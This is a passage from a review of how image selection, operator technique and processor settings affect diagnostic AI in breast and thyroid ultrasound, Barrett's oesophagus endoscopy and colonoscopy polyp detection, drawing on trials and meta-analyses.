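Breast studies include hundreds of lesions, so they give firmer figures for how often the diagnosis changes with the slice. In *Clinical Application of Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Ultrasonography* (2022), a radiologist with 18 years of experience ran S-Detect on two slices of each of 288 lesions, one along a line from the nipple and one at right angles to it. The diagnosis differed between the two slices in 52 lesions (18%). Among lesions that radiologists had rated as low or moderate suspicion, where a second opinion is most useful, it differed in 34 of 127 (27%). Overall accuracy was similar in both planes, so a study using only one plane would not have revealed these differences.

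Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of the Diagnostic Value of S-Detect Technology in Different Planes*, found that S-Detect's classification changed between planes for 88 of 756 lesions (11.6%). For those 88, S-Detect was right about half the time in either plane. Low accuracy is expected here, because exactly one of two conflicting yes-or-no answers is right, so the two accuracies must add up to 100%. Where the planes agreed, S-Detect classified 91.2% of lesions correctly, so an operator who checks both planes can learn which results to distrust.

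The software itself is quite stable when it is given the same images. In *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran it twice on stored images of 398 lesions, at least four weeks apart, and 391 diagnoses (98.2%) stayed the same. Correcting the outline also seems to have little effect on the diagnosis. The radiologist in the 288-lesion study corrected it for 69 lesions, and the diagnosis changed for one.

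Marking the nodule matters more when the operator has to draw the whole outline. Piber, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Computer‐Aided Diagnosis in the Evaluation of Thyroid Nodules*, had two experienced doctors outline 150 nodules on identical images using the program AmCAD-UT. The two doctors' outlines led to the same risk category for 78.7% of nodules and the same recommendation for 84.7%. They led to the same result on whether the nodule was taller than wide for 99.3%, although shape was the least consistent feature when Yang and colleagues compared planes. A test on fixed images can therefore make a feature look reliable when it depends heavily on how the operator holds the probe.

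Running the software on several slices requires a rule for when they disagree. In *Ultrasonography-based radiomics and computer-aided diagnosis in thyroid nodule management*, a nodule counts as malignant if either of two slices is classified as malignant. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Quadri-Planes Method in Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Breast Lesions*, applied the same rule to 512 breast lesions. The software, S-Detect, caught 190 of 200 cancers but wrongly flagged 137 of 312 benign lesions. When they used four slices and required at least two to look malignant, it caught only 175 cancers but wrongly flagged only 58 benign lesions. Some of that change comes from the stricter rule rather than the extra slices.

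### What stored frames leave out

Edström and colleagues point out that earlier studies of S-Detect for the thyroid used images from experienced operators. Those operators had already formed an opinion of the nodule when they saved the frame. Yang and colleagues kept the slices "with the most malignant signs". The sonographers in *Ultrasound radiomics models based on multimodal imaging feature fusion* tried to include as many typical malignant features as possible in each image. This was reasonable because all of their patients had cancer and the aim was to predict its spread, but it means the model was developed on images that show cancer at its most recognizable.

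No test on such a dataset can show whether the model would miss the cancer in a slice nobody saved. Rerunning the model on the stored frames would only suggest that it is very consistent, as it did for Liang and colleagues (2026).

Comparisons between AI and inexperienced doctors have a related weakness. If both read frames that an expert saved, the AI may well do better, but in a clinic without an expert, the AI would have to read frames that the inexperienced doctor saved.

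S-Detect's low overall accuracy in the Copenhagen trial comes from a single cancer, so stored frames may not explain the gap between the trial and retrospective results. Its accuracy was 71.3% in the trial, compared with 89.6% on 115 thyroid nodules in *Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025). But on the trial's four benign nodules, S-Detect was right in about 86% of scans, which is better than its specificity of 78.4% in Zheng's study and 74% in the meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of S-Detect in distinguishing benign and malignant thyroid nodules*. The meta-analysis puts sensitivity at 87%, so S-Detect misses some cancers in other studies too.

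*Enhancing Performance of Breast Ultrasound in Opportunistic Screening Women* tested S-Detect prospectively on 757 patients at nine Chinese medical centres. The software's specificity was 74%, compared with 54% for conventional ultrasound, and its sensitivity was no lower. S-Detect can therefore be useful on average even if its answer for a particular patient sometimes depends on the frame.

### Video and automated scanning

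A model that analyses the whole video of a lesion doesn't need the operator to choose a frame, though somebody still has to find the lesion. Automated breast ultrasound reduces the need for that search too. Staff position a device that moves a wide probe across the breast and records a three-dimensional volume for later review. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* cites multicentre studies of AI for both methods, including a prospective one on handheld video. It also notes that video files are large and slow to annotate, and that many clinics are still building the systems to handle them. Testing whether the diagnosis stays the same when someone else does the scan requires repeat scans of the same patients, because even high accuracy in such studies would not show this.

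Reading more frames should make the answer more consistent, but not necessarily correct. In the Copenhagen trial, a majority vote over everyone's frames would have classified the cancer as benign by about 17 to 3. A video model can also learn how a lesion's edge changes from one slice to the next, but only if its training data include enough cancers. *STACT-Time* (Adam, 2025) used video clips, averaging 91 frames each, of 192 thyroid nodules, only 17 of which were malignant.

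The clips of malignant nodules were also about 30% longer than the others (116 frames compared with 88). Those nodules may have taken longer to scan across, or the operators may have lingered on the ones that worried them. If the operators lingered, clip length would partly reflect their suspicion, much as the choice of a still frame does.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous robotic ultrasound scanning system*, replaced the operator's choices with fixed rules. Their robot arm aimed for a constant pressure, kept the target centred and selected the frame in which the target looked largest. Eight doctors scanned the same artificial thyroid for comparison. The AI's scores varied least on the robot's images, but it classified the doctors' images correctly too, so the steadier scores did not change any diagnosis. An artificial thyroid is also easier to scan than a real one, which moves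 when the patient breathes or swallows.

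## Models trained on images from expert centres

Endoscopy software can analyse the whole live video, so the operator doesn't have to choose a frame. But developers have mostly trained it on images that specialists recorded, and images from an ordinary hospital may look different.

A Dutch-led group has measured the effect of this difference in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower gullet and raises the risk of cancer. Fewer than 1% of patients develop cancer each year, but doctors can often remove early disease through the endoscope, so patients have regular check-ups. The endoscopist looks for neoplasia, which here means severe precancerous change or early cancer. Neoplasia can appear as only a slight change in the pattern of the lining. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspicious areas on the live picture.

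### Why specialists supply the images

Most check-ups take place in community hospitals, where neoplasia is rare. Patients with neoplasia go to referral centres for treatment, so most images of the disease come from those centres. *A deep learning system for detection of early Barrett's neoplasia* (2023) describes a detector trained on 14,046 images of 2,506 patients from 15 centres.

At these centres, experts wash away mucus and bubbles, inflate the gullet to show its wall, and hold the endoscope still. The group's protocol requires a ten-second video of every two centimetres of affected lining, followed by two still images. Routine images are less uniform. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) released 3,095 images from ordinary check-ups at two Dutch hospitals. Lighting and zoom in these images vary with local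 habits and the operator's preferences.

Expert collections also contain far more disease than a community endoscopist sees. Eleven teams trained models on the released images, and Jaspers and colleagues tested the models on about 26,400 images from 12 centres. Of these images, 12% showed neoplasia. When the winning model was set to catch 90% of the neoplastic images, 32% of its alarms were correct. With one neoplastic image per 100 normal ones, which is closer to routine practice, the rarity of disease alone reduced that share to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each true one.

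The effect of the images themselves is harder to isolate. One team's model had an AUC of 0.95 on held-back training images but only 0.77 on the organizers' development images. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the two sets came from different hospitals, operators and patients, and some of the training images had compression faults that the test images lacked.

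### The same images under 16 settings

An endoscopy processor sharpens the picture and adjusts its contrast before displaying it. The Olympus processor in the Dutch work offers two types of enhancement, A and B, each with eight strengths. Technical staff usually choose the setting, and many endoscopists may not know which one they are using.

*Impact of standard enhancement settings of endoscopy systems on performance* (Jong, Kusters and colleagues, 2025) tested two models under all 16 enhancement settings. One detected Barrett's neoplasia, using 6,223 images of 906 patients, nearly all recorded at setting A5. The other classified small polyps in the bowel as precancerous or harmless, using 3,288 images of 969 patients recorded at A3 or A5. The researchers kept a fifth of the patients for testing and used software that imitates the endoscopy processor to produce 16 versions of each test set.

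The table shows the models' results before and after retraining on images converted to the full range of settings. For the polyp classifier, a precancerous polyp counts as disease.

| Model | Sensitivity, original images | Sensitivity across 16 settings | Specificity, original images | Specificity across 16 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett's detector | 90% | 83–92% | 89% | 84–91% |
| Barrett's detector, retrained | 90% | 89–91% | 90% | 90–91% |
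| Polyp classifier | 79% | 78–85% | 63% | 45–63% |
| Polyp classifier, retrained | 78% | 78–80% | 63% | 55–63% |

Every version of a test set has the same lesions, seen from the same camera positions, so if the model's answer changes, the setting must be the reason, provided that the conversion software is accurate. A comparison between two hospitals could not have shown this, because the patients and operators would have differed too. Jong and colleagues support the software's accuracy by noting that converted images look virtually the same as originals. That is fairly weak evidence, since their own results show that differences people hardly notice can change a model's answer. The design also leaves out any effect of the setting on what the endoscopist notices and films.

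Training on an extreme setting made the models less stable. The sensitivity of a Barrett's detector trained only on A8, the strongest type A setting, ranged from 66% to 89% depending on the test setting.

Retraining on varied settings needed no new patients and nearly removed the variation in the Barrett's detector. For the polyp classifier, the spread in specificity fell from 18 percentage points to 8, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The test set probably had only about 110 images of harmless polyps, so 8 points is about nine images. The classifier's median specificity rose only from 59% to 60%.

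The settings seem to cause errors by moving the model's scores up or down relative to its fixed alarm threshold, while hardly affecting its ability to rank diseased images above healthy ones. In *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia*, Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues (2025) ran the 2023 detector on 396 images under the same 16 settings. Across the middle half of the results, sensitivity ranged from 81% to 94% and specificity from 68% to 78%, but AUC, which measures ranking ability, ranged only from 0.88 to 0.91. In principle, a hospital that knew its setting could correct much of this variation by adjusting the threshold.

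### What depends on the endoscopist's hands

In *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025) chose a high-, a moderate- and a low-quality frame of the same part of the gullet from experts' videos for each of 117 patients. The frames differed in how well the gullet was cleaned and expanded, and in lighting and blur, all of which depend on the endoscopist. The group used these frames in place of a direct comparison between expert and community images, which it has not made because community hospitals see too little neoplasia.

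A detector trained only on experts' still images was tested first, followed by one with three changes meant to make it more robust. The 2025 evaluation repeated the test in 122 patients, using the 2023 detector and its successor, which had a larger network and was trained on more varied images.

| Detector | High quality: sensitivity / specificity | Moderate quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
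| Trained on expert stills | 85% / 67% | 62% / 78% | 47% / 83% |
| With three changes | 88% / 81% | 87% / 84% | 78% / 77% |
| 2023 detector | 93% / 67% | 75% / 72% | 61% / 77% |
| Its 2025 successor | 94% / 82% | 82% / 84% | 78% / 89% |

The detector trained on expert stills missed more than half of the neoplasia in the poor-quality frames, while its specificity rose. Jong and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate blur and bad lighting with healthy tissue because its training data included so few poor-quality images of neoplasia. In a clinic, a detector like this would raise fewer alarms on poor-quality images, and the endoscopist might be reassured by the absence of an alarm.

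Poor technique reduced performance more than the enhancement settings did. The 2023 detector's AUC fell from 0.92 on the good frames to 0.75 on the poor ones, a loss that changing the threshold could not fix. Its successor reached 0.89 on the same poor frames, so much of the information was still in the images and the older model had failed to use it.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the stills with about 12,000 video frames from the same group of patients. An endoscopist decides which stills to keep, but a video also includes moments when the view is blurred or dirty. A set of video frames no larger than the original set of stills gave a similar benefit, so the variety of the images seems to have mattered more than their number.

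The second change was to pretrain the model on GastroNet-5M, which contains about five million unlabelled endoscopy images. According to *Artificial intelligence-driven precision management of Helicobacter pylori*, the images came from about 500,000 procedures at eight Dutch centres. They don't have to show Barrett's neoplasia, so its rarity doesn't limit how many can be collected. Pretraining alone raised AUC from 0.83 to 0.95 on good frames but only from 0.71 to 0.76 on poor ones, which widened the gap between good and poor frames. The third change, a newer network design, worsened results on poor frames when used alone. All three changes together raised AUC on poor frames to 0.85.

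The group also tried adding artificial blur and lighting changes to the training images, but this helped little. Simple image processing can't make a clean, open gullet look collapsed and covered in mucus. Altering the training images did work for the enhancement settings, because each setting is a fixed calculation that software can apply to any stored image.

The poor frames are still an imperfect substitute for community images. A bad frame in an expert's video may show the moment before the expert washes the area, whereas a less careful endoscopist may never wash it. Jong and colleagues nevertheless call the successor ready for clinical implementation, and have begun a multicentre prospective study. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 review, however, reports that the move of Barrett's AI into routine practice has not yet been demonstrated, partly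 because image quality varies. Results from live procedures are encouraging. *Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus* describes a first live test in which the software correctly classified nine of ten patients with neoplasia, and reports sensitivities of roughly 85 to 96% for later systems.

### How far a larger collection helps

If variety helps, a much larger and more international collection might help more. In *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026) combined 53 public ultrasound datasets from 17 countries, totalling 456,963 images. They used most of this collection to train SonoBase, a model that traces the edge of an organ or lesion when the user clicks on it or draws a box around it.

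On seven datasets kept out of training, SonoBase's outlines overlapped with the experts' by an average of 64.5% when prompted with one click and 79.8% when prompted with a box. MedSAM2, a model trained on many kinds of medical image, reached 34.4% and 71.5%. One of the seven datasets contained fixed sweeps of pregnant women in Sierra Leone and Tanzania, recorded with handheld probes by operators who had one hour of training. SonoBase scored 73.7% with a click and 77.2% with a box on these sweeps, so it performed about as well on novices' images as on the other unfamiliar datasets.

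SonoBase did less well at measuring the fetal abdomen in the same sweeps. Its average error in abdominal circumference was 18.9 mm with a box, compared with 10.8 mm for the best of three models trained on sweeps from the same project. Adapting SonoBase with 30 local examples reduced its error to 13.7 mm, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap.

SonoBase also had a lot of help in these tests, because the clicks and boxes came from the experts' outlines, in frames where the structure was visible. An operator who cannot recognize the fetal abdomen on the screen could not draw the box. On kidney images, SonoBase's overlap scores differed between scanner manufacturers by only 1.4 points with a box, but by 42.7 points with only a click. Some of the model's apparent robustness to equipment therefore depends on a person marking where the structure is.

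The collection is also less varied than its size suggests, because a single Hungarian heart dataset supplies 54% of the images. Qin and colleagues list the country and scanner for most datasets, but their inventory has no column for who did the scanning or how experienced they were. Developers therefore can't follow Shi and colleagues' recommendation to test on images from operators whose scans were kept out of training. The African sweeps come from known novices, but they also differ from the training data in country and probe, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of the operator.

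### Tissue that never appears in the picture

More varied training can help a model interpret a poor image, but a lesion under mucus or in a blind spot may not appear in the image at all. One response is to warn the endoscopist about poor views during the examination. Jong, Jaspers and colleagues built software that rates blur, cleaning and expansion, and passes only adequate frames to the 2023 detector (*The development and ex vivo evaluation of a computer-aided quality control system*, 2025). Filtering the frames this way raised the detector's sensitivity from 82% to 90% without lowering its specificity.

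The accuracy gain applies only to usable images. The filter removed 442 of the 956 frames with neoplasia, many of which the detector would have flagged. The share of all 956 that the detector flagged fell from 82% to about 48%. But only two patients had all their frames removed, so the filter may do little harm if the endoscopist responds to its warning by cleaning the area and looking again. An endoscopist who ignored the warning would lose many correct alarms. Blur and a collapsed gullet mostly caused missed neoplasia, while mucus and debris mostly caused false alarms.

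The quality checker can't yet identify which parts of the gullet wall the camera has missed. It would have to track the camera's position, and the gullet moves and has few landmarks.

The Barrett's test sets can't measure this kind of miss either. The 2025 evaluation included patients with a visible lesion that the laboratory confirmed as neoplasia and patients with neither a lesion nor neoplasia, but it left out patients whose neoplasia nobody saw during the examination. On experts' videos, the successor had a sensitivity of 96%, compared with 87% for the 2023 detector, but these figures cover only lesions that an expert had found and filmed. If an endoscopist failed to bring one in five lesions into view, the same improvement would raise the share of all lesions flagged from about 70% to 77%, and even a perfect detector could not exceed 80%.

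## Colonoscopy: exposing the bowel wall and recognising polyps

Colonoscopy trials have directly tested the effect of exposing more tissue, which the Barrett's test sets could not measure. In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist pushes a flexible tube with a camera at its tip through the rectum and up to the caecum, where the large bowel begins. Most of the inspection happens during withdrawal, as the endoscopist slowly pulls the tube back, washes and inflates the bowel, and steers the tip to see the wall from different sides. The endoscopist mainly looks for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer over several years, and can usually remove them on the spot.

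The bowel has deep folds and sharp bends. A standard colonoscope looks forward with a viewing angle of 140 to 170 degrees, according to *Flexible Gastro-intestinal Endoscopy*, so it can miss a polyp on the far side of a fold. *Detection of colorectal lesions during colonoscopy* explains that the right side of the bowel, nearest the caecum, is especially difficult to inspect because folds and bends hide lesions there, and more of the lesions are small or flat.

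Mucosal exposure, meaning how much of the bowel lining comes into view, therefore depends heavily on technique. One technique is retroflexion, in which the endoscopist bends the tip of the endoscope back on itself to see the far side of the folds. *Cecal retroflexion is infrequently performed in routine practice* reviewed videos of 119 colonoscopies by 17 endoscopists at an academic hospital. Nine endoscopists never used retroflexion in the caecum and two always did. It lasted a median of 16 seconds, and in nearly half of cases it stopped before the first major bend in the bowel.

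### The adenoma detection rate

The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Cold, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy* that ADR ranges from 8.2% to 68.1% between endoscopists. Some of that range must come from differences between patients, since older people and men have more adenomas.

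A low adenoma detection rate (ADR) is associated with a higher rate of bowel cancer in the years after a colonoscopy that found none, as *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT* notes. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report that a low ADR is also associated with more deaths from these cancers. These are correlations, and endoscopists with a high ADR may also be better at other things, such as removing polyps completely. But missed lesions are a plausible cause. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Colorectal mucosal exposure area assessment using artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that missed lesions account for 57.8% of the cancers that appear after a colonoscopy.

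ADR counts each patient only once, so an endoscopist who finds one adenoma and hurries through the rest of the bowel gets full credit. Many trials therefore also count adenomas per colonoscopy.

Neither figure shows how many adenomas the endoscopist missed. Researchers estimate this with tandem studies, in which the same patient has two colonoscopies in a row. The miss rate is usually the number of adenomas found only the second time, divided by the total found across both examinations, as *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* explains. A widely cited estimate is 22%. The true rate is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out any polyp hidden behind a fold both times.

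### Hidden or overlooked

An endoscopist can miss a polyp because it never came into view, or because it was in view and nobody noticed it. (Cold and colleagues treat polyps under stool or fluid as a separate cause, but for the camera they are hidden too.) The two causes combine as follows:

share of polyps found = share exposed × share of exposed polyps noticed

Suppose, with invented figures, that an endoscopist exposes 80% of the polyps in a group of patients and notices 75% of those. The endoscopist then finds 60% of all the polyps. Another 20% stay hidden, and the remaining 20% appear on the screen but go unnoticed.

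Endoscopists do overlook some polyps that are on the screen. In a Japanese trial, software that prompted them to look towards the edges of the picture raised the adenoma detection rate without lengthening withdrawal of the colonoscope, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*.

CADe addresses the same problem with a neural network trained on images in which experts have marked the polyps. The network examines each frame of the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether to look closer. False alarms are usually brief. In a Chinese trial by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy*, the system raised 1.3 false alarms per colonoscopy. Most came from folds and other features of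 the bowel wall, and about 5% of them lasted longer than a second.

In the example, if CADe raised the share of exposed polyps that are noticed from 75% to 95%, the share of all polyps found would rise from 60% to 76%, but the 20% that are hidden would still be missed.

Trials generally support CADe. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 randomized trials with 38,986 patients. The three products with the most reliable evidence raised ADR by 15 to 26% in relative terms. But CADe adds less when the endoscopist already misses little. In a trial at expert centres, it did not significantly improve detection in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer (AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*). Withdrawals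 in that trial took about 15 minutes, far longer than the usual minimum, which experts recently raised from six minutes to eight.

### The four-group trial in Wuhan

In *Effect of an artificial intelligence-based quality improvement system*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested both software that helps endoscopists notice polyps and software that helps them expose the bowel wall. They randomly assigned 1,076 patients at Renmin Hospital in Wuhan to colonoscopy with no software, with computer-aided detection (CADe), with a withdrawal-speed monitor, or with both.

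The speed monitor tracks how fast the endoscopist withdraws the camera and does not detect polyps. It calculates how similar each frame is to the previous one, since the picture changes more between frames when the camera moves quickly. A needle on a dashboard shows the result and enters a red zone when the endoscopist withdraws too fast. A slower withdrawal gives the endoscopist more time to open up the folds and look around the bends.

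| Group | Patients | ADR | Adenomas per colonoscopy | Patients with an adenoma of 10 mm or more | Frames at excessive speed | Withdrawal time, without procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 271 | 14.8% | 0.17 | 2 | 27.2% | 9.4 min |
| CADe | 268 | 21.3% | 0.24 | 2 | 25.4% | 9.9 min |
| Speed monitor | 269 | 24.5% | 0.28 | 7 | 21.7% | 9.5 min |
| Both | 268 | 30.6% | 0.37 | 13 | 20.8% | 9.5 min |

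Each tool alone significantly raised ADR from the 14.8% seen without software. CADe added 6.5 percentage points (P = 0.045) and the speed monitor added 9.8 (P = 0.004). If each tool kept its full effect when used with the other, the combined rate would be 14.8 + 6.5 + 9.8 = 31.1%, and the group with both tools reached 30.6%. This is consistent with CADe and the monitor helping endoscopists find mostly different polyps.

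But the match could be partly luck. With about 270 patients per group, the margin of error on the difference between the expected and observed rates is about ten percentage points either way. Adding the monitor to CADe made a significant difference (P = 0.024), but adding CADe to the monitor did not (P = 0.213). That second result is compatible with no benefit from CADe, but also with a gain of more than ten points. The difference between CADe alone and the monitor alone was not significant either (P = 0.519).

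Yao and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who withdrew more slowly had time to notice polyps that CADe would otherwise have pointed out. If so, the monitor helped endoscopists notice polyps as well as expose the bowel wall, and the trial separates these two effects less clearly than its design implies.

Average withdrawal time was almost the same with and without the monitor, but endoscopists spent less of that time moving too fast when they used it. Yao and colleagues point out that an endoscopist can hurry through the upper bowel and then linger near the end to reach the required number of minutes. Total time is therefore a poor measure of how carefully each part was inspected.

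The trial took place at a single hospital. The ADR without software was 14.8%, which is very low and left a lot of room for improvement. The patients were fairly young, with an average age of about 51. The endoscopists knew which tools they were using, and those with a speedometer on the screen may have tried harder in other ways too.

Yao and colleagues also report that CADe missed none of the polyps in the two groups that used it. But the trial did not include a second colonoscopy, so this count covers only lesions that somebody had found, as do the results on the Barrett's test sets.

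### Software that monitors withdrawal

Cold and colleagues combined six randomized trials of software that gives feedback on inspection technique, including the Wuhan trial but excluding its CADe groups. Across 5,687 colonoscopies, ADR was 34.7% with the software and 26.5% without it. Withdrawal took only 0.64 minutes longer on average with the software.

Five of the six trials took place in China, where detection rates were low to begin with. In an earlier trial of the Wuhan monitor, endoscopists with one to three years' experience found adenomas in 16% of patients (58 of 355) when they used the software and 8% (27 of 349) when they didn't (Becker's ASC Review's *Real-time quality systems improve adenoma yield during colonoscopy*). The rate doubled but was still low.

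The sixth trial, which Cold also led, took place in Denmark with patients whose stool test had found blood. The counts in the meta-analysis give an ADR of 48.6% with feedback and 43.4% without, a relative increase of about 12%, compared with 52% in the Chinese trials. The Danish software differed in that it analysed the movement of the scope and gave the endoscopist a report after the examination instead of a live warning. The trial introduced the software at three hospitals in turn, so other changes over time could have affected the result.

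In one of the five Chinese trials, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,254 patients at six hospitals to standard colonoscopy or to colonoscopy with an automatic quality-control system, which raised ADR from 22.6% to 32.7%. The system times the withdrawal and prompts the endoscopist to slow down or re-examine a stretch when the picture is unsteady or blurred, and to clean the bowel when needed. But it also includes CADe, and no group used CADe alone, so the ten-point gain could come from better exposure, better noticing or both. Another of the six trials used an earlier version of the same system, so Cold and colleagues' combined result doesn't isolate the effect of exposure either.

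Liu and colleagues recruited only endoscopists with an ADR below 35%. Those who had started below 25% reached 30.0% with the system, while the others reached 27.7% without it and 38.1% with it. Both groups gained about ten points, so the system did not narrow the gap between them, and skill still mattered. The software does not recognize blind spots, and Liu and colleagues think endoscopists also need help looking behind folds and expanding the bowel.

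A speed monitor has the same weakness. An endoscopist who withdraws slowly enough to stay within its limit, but looks straight down the middle of the bowel, will still miss the backs of the folds.

Li and colleagues tried to measure exposure more directly. Their software discards blurred frames and those that show instruments or washing. In each remaining frame, it outlines the part of the lining that is clearly visible, leaving out glare, stool and dark areas, and divides this by the area of the whole picture. The exposure score is the sum over the withdrawal:

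exposure score = Σ (clearly visible lining in a frame / whole view in that frame)

In 510 patients at three Chinese hospitals, ADR was 53.7% when the score was at least 2,000 and 14.2% when it was lower. This difference is far larger than any the trials found, but nobody assigned patients to a high or low score. The high-scoring group had fewer patients from the county hospital and more men. The association remained strong after Li and colleagues adjusted for these differences.

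A more basic problem is that the score counts every clear frame, even when many show the same piece of bowel. An endoscopist can raise it by holding the camera still in front of one clean stretch. Someone who finds a polyp will probably stop to look at it, which also raises the score. So finding adenomas may partly cause the high scores, instead of the other way round. The score is a better measure of how long the endoscopist had a clear view than of how much of the bowel they saw.

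Software can also rate an examination afterwards. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes a program that does this from recorded footage. Such ratings might help an endoscopist improve over time, but they come too late to reveal a hidden polyp during that examination.

### Devices that flatten the folds

Endoscopists can also expose more of the wall with a physical attachment such as Endocuff, a sleeve with soft projections that fits over the tip of the colonoscope. The projections catch the folds and flatten them during withdrawal.

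In a Thai trial of 1,245 people having screening colonoscopies, ADR was 41.9% with neither CADe nor Endocuff, 52.2% with CADe alone, 54.0% with Endocuff alone and 58.8% with both (Aniwan, Mekritthikrai and colleagues (2022), *Computer-aided detection, mucosal exposure device, their combination, and standard colonoscopy*). The combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, which would have given an ADR of 64.3%.

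The number of adenomas per colonoscopy is a better test of the formula, because it counts every adenoma found in a patient. If one tool improved only exposure and the other only noticing, their effects on this number should multiply. In Wuhan, endoscopists found 1.4 times as many adenomas with CADe alone as with no software, and 1.7 times as many with the speed monitor alone. Multiplying these effects predicts 0.40 adenomas per colonoscopy with both tools, close to the observed 0.37. In Thailand, the same calculation predicts 1.72, but the observed number was 1.31.

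Endocuff and CADe may therefore help endoscopists find some of the same polyps. A possible explanation is that flattening a fold also moves a polyp from the edge of the picture, where people tend to overlook it, to somewhere more obvious. The difference between the trials could also be due to chance, or to the much higher detection rate in Thailand.

A larger trial, *Combination of Mucosa-Exposure Device and Computer-Aided Detection for Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Hassan and colleagues, 2023), tested whether Endocuff helps endoscopists who already use CADe. It randomly assigned 1,316 patients at six centres in Italy and Switzerland to CADe with or without Endocuff. ADR was 49.6% with Endocuff and 44.0% without (P = 0.04), and withdrawal took equally long. The 5.6-point gain is only just statistically significant, but it is close to the 6.6 points that Endocuff added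 to CADe in Thailand. The baseline detection rate was also much more typical than in Wuhan.

The COMBAT trial found no such benefit. Rocchetto and colleagues (2025), in *Added value of a balloon-based mucosal exposure device*, studied 644 people with a positive stool test. All had colonoscopy with CADe, and for half of them the colonoscope had a balloon designed to stretch out the folds. ADR was 55.4% with the balloon and 59.1% without it (P = 0.32). The balloon also didn't help identify patients with high-risk findings, such as five or more adenomas or one advanced adenoma. The result is consistent with a true gain in ADR of about four points at most.

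*Author commentary on Simone Rocchetto et al* (2025) suggests that CADe alone may already maximize detection. This can't be the whole explanation, because CADe cannot mark a polyp behind a fold. By the formula, exposing more polyps should increase detection more with CADe than without it, since the endoscopist notices a larger share of the exposed polyps. The explanation is more plausible if these endoscopists were already exposing nearly all of the bowel wall, or if most patients with a hidden adenoma also had a visible one, because also finding the hidden one would not change ADR. Alternatively, the balloon may be less effective than Endocuff, but no trial described here has tested this.

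### Large adenomas

Large adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, and exposure seems to matter more for finding them than for smaller ones. A polyp of a centimetre or more is hard to overlook once it is on the screen, so if an endoscopist misses one, it was probably hidden. In Wuhan, CADe alone did not increase the number of patients with a large adenoma, but both groups with the speed monitor had more such patients. Similarly, in Cold and colleagues' meta-analysis, endoscopists found advanced adenomas, which include large ones and those with worrying features under the microscope, in 10.6% of patients with feedback software and 6.7% without.

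The other trials are less encouraging. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Spadaccini and colleagues found a significant increase in advanced adenomas. In Thailand, the rate was 7.7% with neither tool, 8.3% with either one and 13.6% with both. It would be odd for two tools that have almost no effect separately to have such a large effect together, and the increase amounts to only about 16 patients. The Wuhan comparison also rests on few patients, as only 24 across all four groups had a large adenoma.

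### How much lost exposure would cancel the benefit

Poorer exposure can cancel the gain from CADe. In the invented example, CADe raised the share of polyps found from 60% to 76% with exposure unchanged at 80%. If the endoscopist became less thorough and exposed only 63% of the polyps, the share found would fall back to about 60% (0.63 × 0.95). A test on recorded video would not reveal this loss, because the software would still work as well as before on every polyp that reached the screen.

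In general, the benefit disappears when

exposure with CADe = exposure without CADe × (noticing without CADe / noticing with CADe)

A fall in exposure from 80% to 63% is large, but a smaller fall would cancel the benefit of a less effective program. If CADe raised the share of exposed polyps that are noticed only from 75% to 80%, the gain would disappear once exposure fell to 75%. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* gives separate estimates for different products, ranging from no increase in adenomas per colonoscopy to a 56% increase. If exposure did not change in the underlying trials, the best product would still break even with exposure at 51%, while with the worst, any fall in exposure would mean finding fewer adenomas than without CADe.

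This calculation gives all polyps equal weight. The extra polyps found with CADe are mostly small, whereas a hurried withdrawal can leave polyps of any size out of view. A patient could therefore be worse off even though the endoscopist finds slightly more polyps than before.

Endoscopists in the Wuhan trial apparently did not hurry when they had CADe. Those with CADe alone moved too fast in 25.4% of frames, compared with 27.2% for those without software, and their withdrawals were about half a minute longer. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, the endoscopists knew they were in a trial, and measuring speed would not detect someone who withdraws slowly but no longer looks behind the folds.

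## Colonoscopy: why trials and routine practice gave different results

A meta-analysis of 21 randomized trials with more than 18,000 patients found an ADR of 44.0% with CADe and 35.9% without it, a relative increase of nearly a quarter, according to *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*. However, many hospitals saw little or no improvement when they began using such software in routine practice.

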